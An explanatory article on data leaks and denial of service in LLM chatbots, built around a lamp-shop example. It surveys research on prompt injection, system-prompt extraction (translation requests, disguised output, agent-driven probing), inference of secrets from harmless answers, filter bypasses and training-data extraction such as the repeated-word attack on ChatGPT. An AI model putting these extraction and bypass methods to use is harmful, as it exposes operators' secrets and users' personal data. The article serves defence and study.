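# Data leaks and denial of service in LLM chatbots: two kinds of security failure

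## What confidentiality and availability mean for a chatbot

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build chatbots on such models to answer customers, search internal documents and help with office work, and most of these jobs require access to restricted information. A chatbot fails at confidentiality when it discloses information to someone who has no right to it, and at availability when it doesn't answer or answers too late to be of use. Either failure can come from an attack or an accident. Security engineers use both terms for computers of every kind, but chatbots also fail in ways that other systems don't, mostly because of how a language model handles text.

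### One request, step by step

Take an online shop that sells lamps and runs a customer-service chatbot. A customer, Ana, logs in and asks when her lamp will arrive.

The shop's software sends the model a longer text that ends with Ana's question. The text starts with the system prompt, the instructions that the developer writes in advance and usually does not show to users. Here the developer instructs the model to be polite, follow the returns policy, and offer an annoyed customer a refund of up to 15% but never mention the ceiling. Next come descriptions of tools, which are functions that the model can ask the software to run, such as cancelling an order. The software then adds Ana's order record from the shop's database, which includes her name, address, purchases and note for the courier. The hidden context is everything in this text that Ana does not see.

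The model receives all of it as one stream of tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. Nothing in the stream reliably separates the shop's instructions from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace many of the security problems of LLM applications to this, because an attacker can place instructions where the developer expects data. This is called prompt injection. Ana could attempt it herself by typing commands into the chat. Somebody else could hide instructions in a product review that the chatbot reads while it answers her, which is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as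 a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, which they can't do with a language model.

To produce an answer, the model first processes the whole input in one pass. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses again when computing later tokens. The server stores these in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If each cycle takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 100 tokens takes two seconds and an answer of 6,000 tokens takes two minutes.

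The KV cache grows with every token. If a model has 80 layers and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value, the cache needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes up about 2.6 gigabytes. If the chips have 40 gigabytes free after loading the model, they can hold about fifteen such conversations at once, and any additional users have to wait.

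Ana's request also shares the chips with other users' requests. For each new token, the chips must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and this takes about as long for a dozen users as for one. Servers therefore run many users' requests through the model together, which engineers call batching. Batching makes the service far cheaper, but it also makes Ana's wait depend partly on what other users ask.

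An output filter checks the answer before it reaches her. The filter may be a simple program that looks for card numbers or a second model that judges the text. A filter that checks the complete answer has to hold it back until the last token, so stricter checking slows the response somewhat. Finally, the software writes the exchange to a log, which the shop's staff use to investigate complaints.

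| Part of the system | What may need to stay secret | What can run out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The refund ceiling, the workings of internal tools | Space in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once |
| Order database | Names, addresses and purchases of every customer | Simultaneous look-ups |
| Model | Its weights, and any training text it has memorized | Computing time on the chips |
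| KV cache | The conversation in numerical form | Memory on the chips |
| Batch | Other customers' requests | Places for further requests |
| Output filter | The rules it applies | The filter's own computing time |
| Log | Full transcripts, long after the chat has ended | Storage |

The shop's budget also belongs in the right-hand column. If the shop rents its model from a provider and pays by the token, a surge of requests may run up a bill that forces it to switch the chatbot off, even if the machines can handle the load.

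### The three security properties

US law defines three properties that information security is supposed to protect. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes its wording from section 3542 of title 44 of the United States Code. Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", which includes the means of protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Congress revised the underlying act in 2014 but kept the essentials of all three definitions, as Dover notes in the textbook chapter *FISMA*.

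Whether an answer breaches confidentiality depends on who is authorized to see it. A chatbot can properly tell Ana her own address, but giving the same answer to her neighbour is a breach. Identifying a leak therefore requires knowing who asked and what that person may see, while an output filter often has only the text of the answer. Availability similarly depends on what counts as "timely", since a delay is a failure only if the answer comes later than users need it or the operator has promised it.

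The standard also grades the harm from losing each property. The impact is low if the loss could be expected to have a limited adverse effect on an organization's operations, its assets or individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. One system can have very different grades for different properties. An afternoon without the lamp shop's chatbot would lose the shop some sales and goodwill. A leaked address may matter little to most customers but a great deal to one who is hiding from a violent former partner. For a chatbot that directs callers to emergency care, an hour's outage might well do more harm than a leak.

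### How NIST classifies attacks on generative AI

The 2004 standard covers information systems in general. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content, by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to disrupt the ability of other users or processes to get "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality". A customer who locks up only his own chat window doesn't cause an availability breakdown, because nobody else loses access. In a privacy compromise, the attacker tries to gain unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information that belongs to the system. That information includes the training data, the model's weights and architecture, and whatever the model can consult while it works, such as the lamp shop's order records.

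The scheme has two more classes. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. Misuse enablement means getting around the owner's restrictions, for instance to get dangerous instructions that the model would normally refuse to give.

The scheme classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, so the same technique can appear in several classes. Prompt injection appears in all four. For example, an instruction hidden in a product review might make the lamp shop's chatbot send Ana's address to a stranger, or refuse every question about that product.

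The scheme covers only attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, giving inaccuracy as an example. This limit is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks but too narrow for an account of how chatbots fail. If a programming error attaches the wrong order record to a conversation, the stranger who reads Ana's address learns the same thing a thief would have learned. A chatbot that has lost power is as unavailable as one disabled by an attack. The 2004 definitions cover such accidents because they are based on what has gone wrong with the information, regardless of motive.

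The label "privacy compromise" also covers more than privacy in the ordinary sense. Privacy usually concerns people, such as Ana's interest in who knows her address, while confidentiality concerns any information with a restriction on it. The 15% refund ceiling is a trade secret, so if the chatbot reveals it, the shop loses money, but this doesn't harm anyone's privacy. Vassilev and colleagues still count a stolen model architecture as a privacy compromise. They explain in a footnote that a privacy violation in this sense is a loss of confidential information about the model, which may or may not lead to further harm to individuals. Conversely, if the shop analyses Ana's chats to guess at her state of health and shows the result only to authorized employees, it has kept to every access restriction, but Ana could still reasonably object that it has invaded her privacy. "Confidentiality" is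 therefore the better word for the security property, and leaks of personal data are the most sensitive breaches of it.

### Where the two risks stand in OWASP's 2026 list

Besides definitions, a shop needs to know which risks to worry about first. Many developers turn to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organization that publishes free security guidance. In the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published on 3 August, OWASP (2026) ranks the risks it considers most critical for applications that use a language model. Three of the ten entries directly concern confidentiality and availability.

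Sensitive information disclosure ranks second, as it did in the previous edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as the exposure of confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorized channel. The chatbot's answer is one channel. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the list, also lists logs, retrieved text, and the timing and token length of responses.

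Hidden context exposure, ranked eighth, replaces "system prompt leakage", which was seventh in the previous edition. The new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the application gives the model but doesn't show the user. In the lamp shop example, leaking the refund ceiling would fall under this entry and leaking the order record under sensitive information disclosure, although the model receives both in the same stream of tokens.

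Unbounded consumption stands sixth, up from tenth. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, it occurs when an application permits "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". An inference is one run of the model to produce an answer. The results can be a disrupted service, a ruinous bill or the theft of the model by cloning, in which someone collects enough answers to build an imitation. Cloning is a loss of confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues class the extraction of models under privacy compromise. OWASP's entry therefore covers more than denial of service, the deliberate disruption of a service. The 2023 list kept the two separate, with "model denial of service" in fourth place and "model theft" in tenth, according to Respan's comparison of the editions. Such overlaps contribute to the disagreement over whether leaks and outages are separate classes of risk.

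The rankings are based mostly on opinion. Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one-quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes the OWASP document, reports 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and the project built classifiers to sort them, according to Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, quoted by ReversingLabs.

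Voters' ranking of sensitive information disclosure closely matched the incident records, so its second place is one of the better-supported ranks on the list. Prompt injection ranks first but would drop out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this gap to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed injections, or if the databases, which mainly catalogue flaws in software products, had no good place to record them.

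Unbounded consumption climbed four places, the most of any entry by Invicti's own figures, although Invicti says that excessive agency (damage from chatbots with too many powers) climbed the most, with a rise of three. Invicti attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to a new framing of the entry around cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger a very expensive computation. Infosecurity Magazine instead reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs involved in tackling the problem. Either explanation could be true even if attacks on availability have not become more frequent. The rankings of second place for leaks and sixth for unbounded consumption also don't show that chatbots leak more often than they go down, because these databases probably don't collect ordinary outages that involve no attacker or software vulnerability.

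### Three cases to classify

Three things go wrong at the lamp shop in the same week, and each customer complains that the chatbot "failed".

On Monday a man asks a shop's chatbot about his delivery and gets a prompt, polite reply containing another customer's name and address. On Wednesday a woman asks whether a lamp is in stock and waits ten minutes for the correct answer. On Friday the chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a lamp, although the shop's policy, stated correctly in the system prompt, allows 14.

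Revealing the order record is a failure of confidentiality, even if the man never meant to see it and forgot the address at once. The service was fully available to him. The ten-minute stall is a failure of availability. The answer was right and nobody learned anything they should not have, but a shopper who wants to buy a lamp tonight has probably left by then. The same delay would hardly count as a failure if the shop had promised a reply by email within a day.

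The wrong answer about returns is neither a confidentiality failure nor an availability failure, because the customer was entitled to the information and the reply came quickly. It is not a loss of integrity under the 2004 standard either, since that requires information to be improperly altered or destroyed, and the policy is intact. Under the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, it would be an integrity violation only if an attacker had caused it. OWASP lists it separately as misinformation, in seventh place. If "reliable access" also covered wrong answers, every mistake a chatbot makes would count as an outage, and the word "outage" would no longer help anyone find the fault.

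## Leaks of system prompts and other hidden instructions

The lamp shop's system prompt contains the refund ceiling and an instruction never to mention it. A customer who learns the ceiling will probably ask for the full 15% every time. He can try to persuade the chatbot to repeat its instructions, which doesn't require breaking into the shop's computers. Researchers call this prompt extraction.

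### Why a model can repeat its instructions

Developers train chatbots to repeat, summarize, translate and reformat text on request. The model receives the system prompt and the customer's message in the same stream of tokens, so it can do any of this to the shop's instructions as easily as to text in the customer's message.

Software labels the parts of the stream by role, such as system, user or tool. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, point out that these labels are conventions and don't separate the parts architecturally. An instruction such as "Never mention the ceiling" is text in the same stream as the customer's messages, and both affect the model's reply. Developers can train a model to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's request, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. But the model learns this ordering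 from examples, and the training can fail on a request unlike any of them.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, examined how an attacker's words compete with the secrecy instruction inside three small open models. To produce each new token, a model scores all the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes. The conversion is exponential, so a token that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. In successful attacks, the attacker's words scored slightly higher than the secrecy instruction, and the conversion turned this small difference in score into a large difference in weight. In the model Mistral-7B, 8.7% of the attacker's tokens had a score of zero or more, compared with 5.8% of the instruction's. The imbalance was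 present from the first token of the answer.

The shift of weight away from the secrecy instruction might be a result of the model's compliance rather than its cause. Yang and colleagues built a defence that moves the weight back, and it reduced leaks. But they also trained the defence to refuse attacks outright, so the drop in leaks doesn't show whether the shift causes compliance.

### How often extraction works

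Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, ran an early systematic test of such leaks. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, secret prompts from three collections: 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 requests shared by ChatGPT users, and 153 descriptions of roles for a chatbot to play. They could use up to 105 queries to extract each prompt, five written by hand and 100 paraphrases written by GPT-4. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

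They measured success in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. An approximate match requires at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the guess in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a 200-token prompt, that means at least 180 tokens. By the approximate measure, the attack recovered between 68% of prompts (from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model) and 95% (from the largest Llama 2 model). From GPT-4, it recovered 86% of prompts approximately and 63% exactly. Vassilev and colleagues cautiously summarize the result as more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and data set.

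None of these models was instructed to keep the prompt secret, and all of them are now obsolete. Yang and colleagues instead tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. The prompts of 1,064 applications leaked, at rates between 81% and 93.5% depending on the platform. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction against it. This figure doesn't show how much such instructions help, because nobody could check how many of the prompts that stayed hidden also included one.

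In the broadest recent test, Serpa and colleagues selected 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many developers' models. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it, not even in translation, riddles or games. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to obtain the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio. A single request to translate the instructions into French was enough to obtain the code from 116 models, despite the ban on translation. The agent tried French before other languages, so the high count doesn't show that French works better.

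The 50 models that did not reveal the code include most of the newest commercial ones, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed it. Newer versions did not always do better, since GPT-5 kept the code secret but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Several strong models with freely downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also failed. A shop that chooses a cheap or older model can't assume it will resist as well as the best ones.

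Serpa and colleagues caution that a captured code shows only that the model put a user's request above its instructions at least once. A model might protect a credit card number better than a meaningless string. A model that never revealed its code has resisted only this team's attempts. That is still some evidence of security, since the team ran roughly 2,700 further conversations with the most resistant models and captured only one more code.

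Long prompts are harder to copy in full. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried an existing attack on 150 prompts, from simple ones of about 100 tokens to commercial ones of more than 4,000. The copies got steadily worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when the application showed only the final answer and not the model's intermediate reasoning. These obstacles protect the whole prompt, which a competitor would want, better than they protect a single line such as the refund ceiling.

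### Secrets in harmless answers

A model can also leak a secret without repeating any of it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a secret number in the context of eight commercial models and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. But one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, revealed its code in a separate test when Serpa and colleagues asked indirectly, so refusing direct requests is weak evidence that a model will protect a secret. Fairoze and colleagues then gave the models harmless tasks and trained a small separate model to guess the number from the answers.

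In the best configuration, the attack recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a one-in-10,000 chance for a blind guess. Against two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, it did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

The proposed explanation is that a model avoids the value it has to protect. If a chatbot makes up many example figures and never uses a 7, the absence suggests that 7 is the secret. Fairoze and colleagues found that a longer secrecy instruction could make this leak much worse. They correctly guessed 5% of the digits Claude Opus 4.6 was protecting when it had a one-line instruction, which is no better than chance, and 64% when it had a long policy.

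The attack works only if the attacker knows how many digits the secret has and has first collected many answers from the same model for training. The instruction must also name the protected value. But a two-digit refund ceiling protected by an explicit ban meets this last condition, and its length is easy to guess.

Secret words can leak in a similar way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were given a secret word and wrote stories without being allowed to mention it or hint at it. A guesser choosing between two options was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. When the model was told to avoid all associations with the word, it overcorrected, and the guesser was right only 25% of the time. A guesser who knew this could pick the other option and be right 75% of the time.

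### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Language models can invent a plausible system prompt, so an outsider who extracts one from a chatbot still has to check whether it is real. The usual method is to ask for the prompt repeatedly, in different ways, and compare the answers. Answers copied from a real prompt should agree more closely than invented ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extracted texts to estimate from such agreement how much of the true prompt an answer contained. When the model was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time, except for answers from Alpaca-7B (80%). They also had Claude 3 Sonnet output its instructions in several languages and translated the results back. The versions agreed with each other and largely with a prompt already made public, but all lacked the same three of its sentences and had the same additional one. Zhang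 and colleagues think the prompt had probably changed in the meantime. Yang and colleagues asked the developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise, they accepted a result only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten repetitions and two reviewers agreed.

Agreement between repeated answers is weaker evidence when the content is generic. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models and counted an extraction as successful if the answers were similar enough to one another. All 41 models met that standard, but 68% of the recovered texts contained only basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and harmless, and only 2% were verbatim. A model trained to describe itself as helpful will do so every time, whether or not a hidden prompt contains that instruction. Repeated answers can also agree on something false,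 as when six of the models consistently named the wrong company as their developer.

The method did better where Zheng and colleagues could check its results against a real prompt. Their version of Grok 4.1 Fast's instructions scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning (1 is identical) against the text that xAI, the model's developer, had published. The "100% success" in their paper is best read as a measure of how consistently models answer questions about themselves.

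Developers can detect leaks from their own chatbot much more easily by planting a canary, a unique made-up secret, as Serpa and colleagues did with their code. The code has 16 characters, each with 62 possible values, so a model won't produce it by chance. Searching for the canary misses paraphrased and partial leaks, so it tends to undercount them.

A similarity score can mislead even when the true prompt is available for comparison. Li and colleagues changed an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings into an instruction to refuse to do either. A common measure of word overlap gave this opposite version 84 out of 100 and gave a faithful rewording in a different format 27.

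### Defences and how they fail

The easiest defence is to instruct the model not to reveal its prompt, as the lamp shop already does. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models of early 2026 with known prompts. The instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and the true prompt by 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though the similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described the known kinds of attack lowered the average by 18.4%, but every model still scored above 0.5. The findings of Fairoze and colleagues also suggest that long instructions can have a drawback of their own.

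A second defence compares each answer with the system prompt before the user sees the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any answer containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It completely stopped the basic attack on the three models they name, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise the output, for example by putting a symbol between the words, and recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model despite the filter. The small Alpaca-7B leaked almost nothing because it couldn't follow the request, so the filter protected the less capable models best. Translation has the same effect. Microsoft's Bing Chat withheld its prompt in English but released it in Japanese. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet proven such defences rigorous.

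A stricter filter would also block useful answers. For example, the lamp shop's prompt contains the returns policy, and a customer who asks about returns should get an answer very close to the policy's wording.

Developers can also protect a prompt by adding a decoy for the model to reveal instead, or by replacing the prompt with strings of numbers that steer the model in the same way but can't be read as text. Yang and colleagues compared these methods on 50 prompts and three small open models. A language model graded, from 1 to 10, how much leaked and how useful the answers to ordinary questions remained.

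| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy prompt | 5.3–6.2 | 6.3–7.2 |
| PromptKeeper, a statistical check of the output | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation, numbers in place of text | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 |
| SysVec, numbers in place of text | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |

With the decoy, the chatbot stayed useful but still leaked its prompt. Replacing the prompt's text with numbers nearly stopped the leaks, but the numbers are trained to reproduce the prompt's effect on a limited set of examples and lose whatever the examples don't cover. Yang and colleagues say their own defence protects as well as the numeric methods and gives answers that are over 33% more useful on average. All of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The numeric methods also require access to the model's internals,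 which a shop that rents a model by the token doesn't have.

Developers can also screen incoming queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. It works well on crude attempts in a single message, but less well on an attacker who spreads the request over several turns and adapts. Detectors built for other purposes don't transfer easily. In Yang and colleagues' test, a prompt injection detector caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries. It is designed to flag attempts to hijack the chatbot's task, and many of those queries don't do that in any obvious way.

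The remaining defence is to keep secrets out of the prompt. The lamp shop could let its payment software reject any refund above 15% and tell the model only to propose a refund and wait for approval. The model can't reveal the limit because it never received it. A patient customer may still find the limit by asking for 30%, then 20%, then 10%, but software can restrict the number of attempts. A shop can remove a password or a threshold from the prompt, but it can't remove the description of the job, because the model needs that to work.

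### Whether a system prompt is a secret at all

Li and colleagues call system prompts key intellectual property of LLM services, and Zhang and colleagues mention a website that sells prompts. Zhang and colleagues also note that many companies build on a model that anyone can rent, so the prompt is most of what distinguishes their products. Every prompt that leaked in Yang and colleagues' survey contained enough of the application's logic to copy it.

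The other argument for secrecy is that a leaked prompt helps attackers. Zheng and colleagues see extraction as reconnaissance, because an attacker who reads that a model gives fuller answers in an "educational context" can supply that context. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a programming assistant, that allowed attackers to use the leaked instructions to exploit a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files.

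The opposing view is that security must not depend on a secret that so many attackers can obtain. In its 2025 guidance, which Serpa and colleagues quote, OWASP warns developers not to treat the system prompt as secret or rely on it for security. xAI has published Grok's system prompt on GitHub, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted a version of Claude 3's in March 2024. Companies differ on whether to treat extraction as a flaw. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings, Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy is that such safety issues don't suit a bug bounty programme, because they aren't individual bugs a programmer can fix.

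Li and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. They run a further attack, such as a prompt injection, once with the extracted prompt and once without it, and take the difference between the success rates. If the attack works 30% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it, the leak raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. A difference of zero would mean that keeping the prompt secret contributed nothing to security, although the prompt could still have commercial value.

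Suppose the lamp shop's prompt contained only rules of tone: be friendly, write short sentences, never use exclamation marks. Any customer could infer most of these rules from a few replies. A competitor might save an afternoon's work by copying them, but an attacker would gain nothing. The case for secrecy is weakest for a prompt like this, and the shop could publish it.

A prompt with filter rules is harder to judge. It might include a rule that the chatbot must refuse questions about other customers unless the user claims to be a courier. Anyone who reads this rule knows what to claim. Keeping it secret helps somewhat, because an attacker then has to find the exception by trial and error and may give up or attract notice. But the real flaw is that the chatbot accepts the claim without verification, and hiding the rule doesn't fix that. The shop should check couriers' identities in its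 software and can then keep the prompt private as an extra obstacle.

If the prompt contains the password to the shop's order database, one successful extraction exposes every customer's data, and the shop has to change the password at once. Both camps advise against storing passwords in prompts, since anyone who values secrecy wouldn't keep one where a request for a translation might reveal it. Some developers still do it, and Yang and colleagues found access credentials in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, including the key to a paid map service in a popular travel planner.

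So the dispute is mostly about the middle kind of prompt and about commercial value. On security, the evidence favours OWASP's position, because a model that resists current attempts to extract its prompt may not resist later ones. A company can still reasonably keep its prompt secret for commercial reasons, as long as the system stays secure if the prompt leaks.

### From system prompts to hidden context

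The same requests that extract a system prompt can extract anything else in the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that a user can sometimes obtain database rows or passages of a PDF simply by asking, although the developer meant the chatbot only to summarize them. In Yang and colleagues' survey, 4.7% of the leaked prompts exposed content from private documents attached to the application, and 5.1% exposed its workflow, such as the names of tools and the inputs they take. Zheng and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, obtain the instructions of its subagents, the helper programs that do parts of a job for it, after the subagents had at first refused to disclose them.

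This is probably why OWASP widened "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" in 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new list reflects the growing use of agents, which act through tools, and of chatbots that retrieve documents. In such systems, the developer's own instructions may be a small part of what the user doesn't see. Under the old name, a shop could have removed the secrets from its system prompt, moved the refund ceiling into the description of the refund tool, and considered the problem solved, even though the model would still have read the ceiling as part of the same input.

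## Leaks of training data

Even if the lamp shop removes every secret from its hidden context, its chatbot can still leak text from the model's training data. Researchers use "memorization" for the storing of particular training text in a model's weights, and "extraction" for getting the model to output that text. An attacker can extract training text without access to the shop's instructions or database.

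### How training stores particular text

During training, software has the model predict each next token in a piece of text, compares the predictions with the actual tokens, and adjusts the weights to make the actual tokens more probable. *AI Safety*, a student thesis on memorization (Savine, 2024), points out that in theory a model would score best by memorizing the next token for every passage in its training data. In practice there is far too much text for that, and most adjustments teach the model general patterns such as grammar. But general patterns don't help it predict the phone number that follows "call Ana on", so it can predict those digits only by storing them.

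A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data. Each occurrence changes the weights slightly. Training on later text may undo the change from a single occurrence, but repeated occurrences keep pushing the weights in the same direction. This is why models can often recite software licences and famous poems.

Larger models have more weights in which to store details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that 0.77% of the tokens produced by a model with 3 billion parameters belonged to passages copied from its training data, compared with 1.44% for a model with 7 billion parameters from the same family. The paper also found more copying in models trained for longer than their size required. Companies often train models this way because a small model trained for longer is cheaper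 to run.

A passage is also usually easier to extract when the prompt contains more of the exact text that precedes it. "Your parcel will" has millions of possible continuations, but fifty words from one particular email may fit only that email.

### The standard test and its probabilistic version

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the model produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). Nasr and colleagues chose the same length for a match after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Earlier studies they cite found that many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data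 in the standard test.

The standard test for memorization requires a copy of the training text, which an attacker usually doesn't have. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguish discoverable memorization, which this test measures, from extractable memorization, which covers text an attacker can recover without access to the training data.

The test can also miss text that ordinary users would see. Testers usually use greedy decoding, which makes the model choose the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer each time. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 100% at 49 of the 50 positions, but at the other position gives the correct token 40% and a wrong one 45%. Greedy decoding never reproduces the passage, but a chatbot that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as most do, reproduces it in 40% of attempts.

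Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic version in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). It asks how likely the passage is to appear at least once in a given number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

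1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges this to n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where n is the number of attempts needed for a chance p of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q) and the attacker wants a 90% chance overall, n must be at least log 0.1 / log 0.99, or 229.1, so the attacker needs 230 attempts. Ten attempts would give a chance of less than 10%.

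A model can have memorized a passage very strongly even if q is only 1%. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 91% reproduces the passage only about once in a hundred attempts.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They prompted it with short strings from the public internet and searched Google by hand for its outputs. According to Nasr and colleagues, this confirmed about 600 memorized passages, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data. Carlini and colleagues warned that the true figure was probably much higher, since checking by hand was so slow.

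Nasr and colleagues showed that an earlier attack for extracting training data had worked far better than anyone had been able to verify. They ran it on nine models with public training data and used a sorted index to search that data automatically. Each model produced a billion tokens, which contained between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token passages from its training data.

ChatGPT at first looked much safer. When Nasr and colleagues tested one version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages they could find on the web. But when they asked it to repeat a single word endlessly, it did so several hundred times and then drifted into other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied from its training data, which it now emitted about 150 times as often as before. The researchers think the repetition made the model abandon its trained chat style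 and fall back on continuing text from the internet.

The researchers spent $200 on fees and collected more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and confirmed it in 16.9% of them, including an email signature with a person's contact details. They estimated that an attacker with more money could obtain about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at the same rate as a much smaller model.

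Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company 90 days to address it before publishing. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried, and Ahmed and colleagues describe it as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT.

The trick matters mainly because it showed that chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and asked for the next 50 tokens. It produced them exactly in only 3.5% of cases. A developer relying on this test would have missed nearly all of the text that the model had already reproduced.

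An attacker must also separate memorized text from invented text. Nasr and colleagues could check output against nine terabytes of web data, but someone looking for private messages has no such collection to search. They can instead use membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. A common measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Text that repeats one phrase endlessly also has low perplexity, so Carlini and colleagues compared the score with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. A text that the model predicts easily but the program can't shrink much is more likely to come from the training data.

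### Whole books from commercial models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They mostly chose books that an openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized. Eleven of the 13 were under copyright in the United States.

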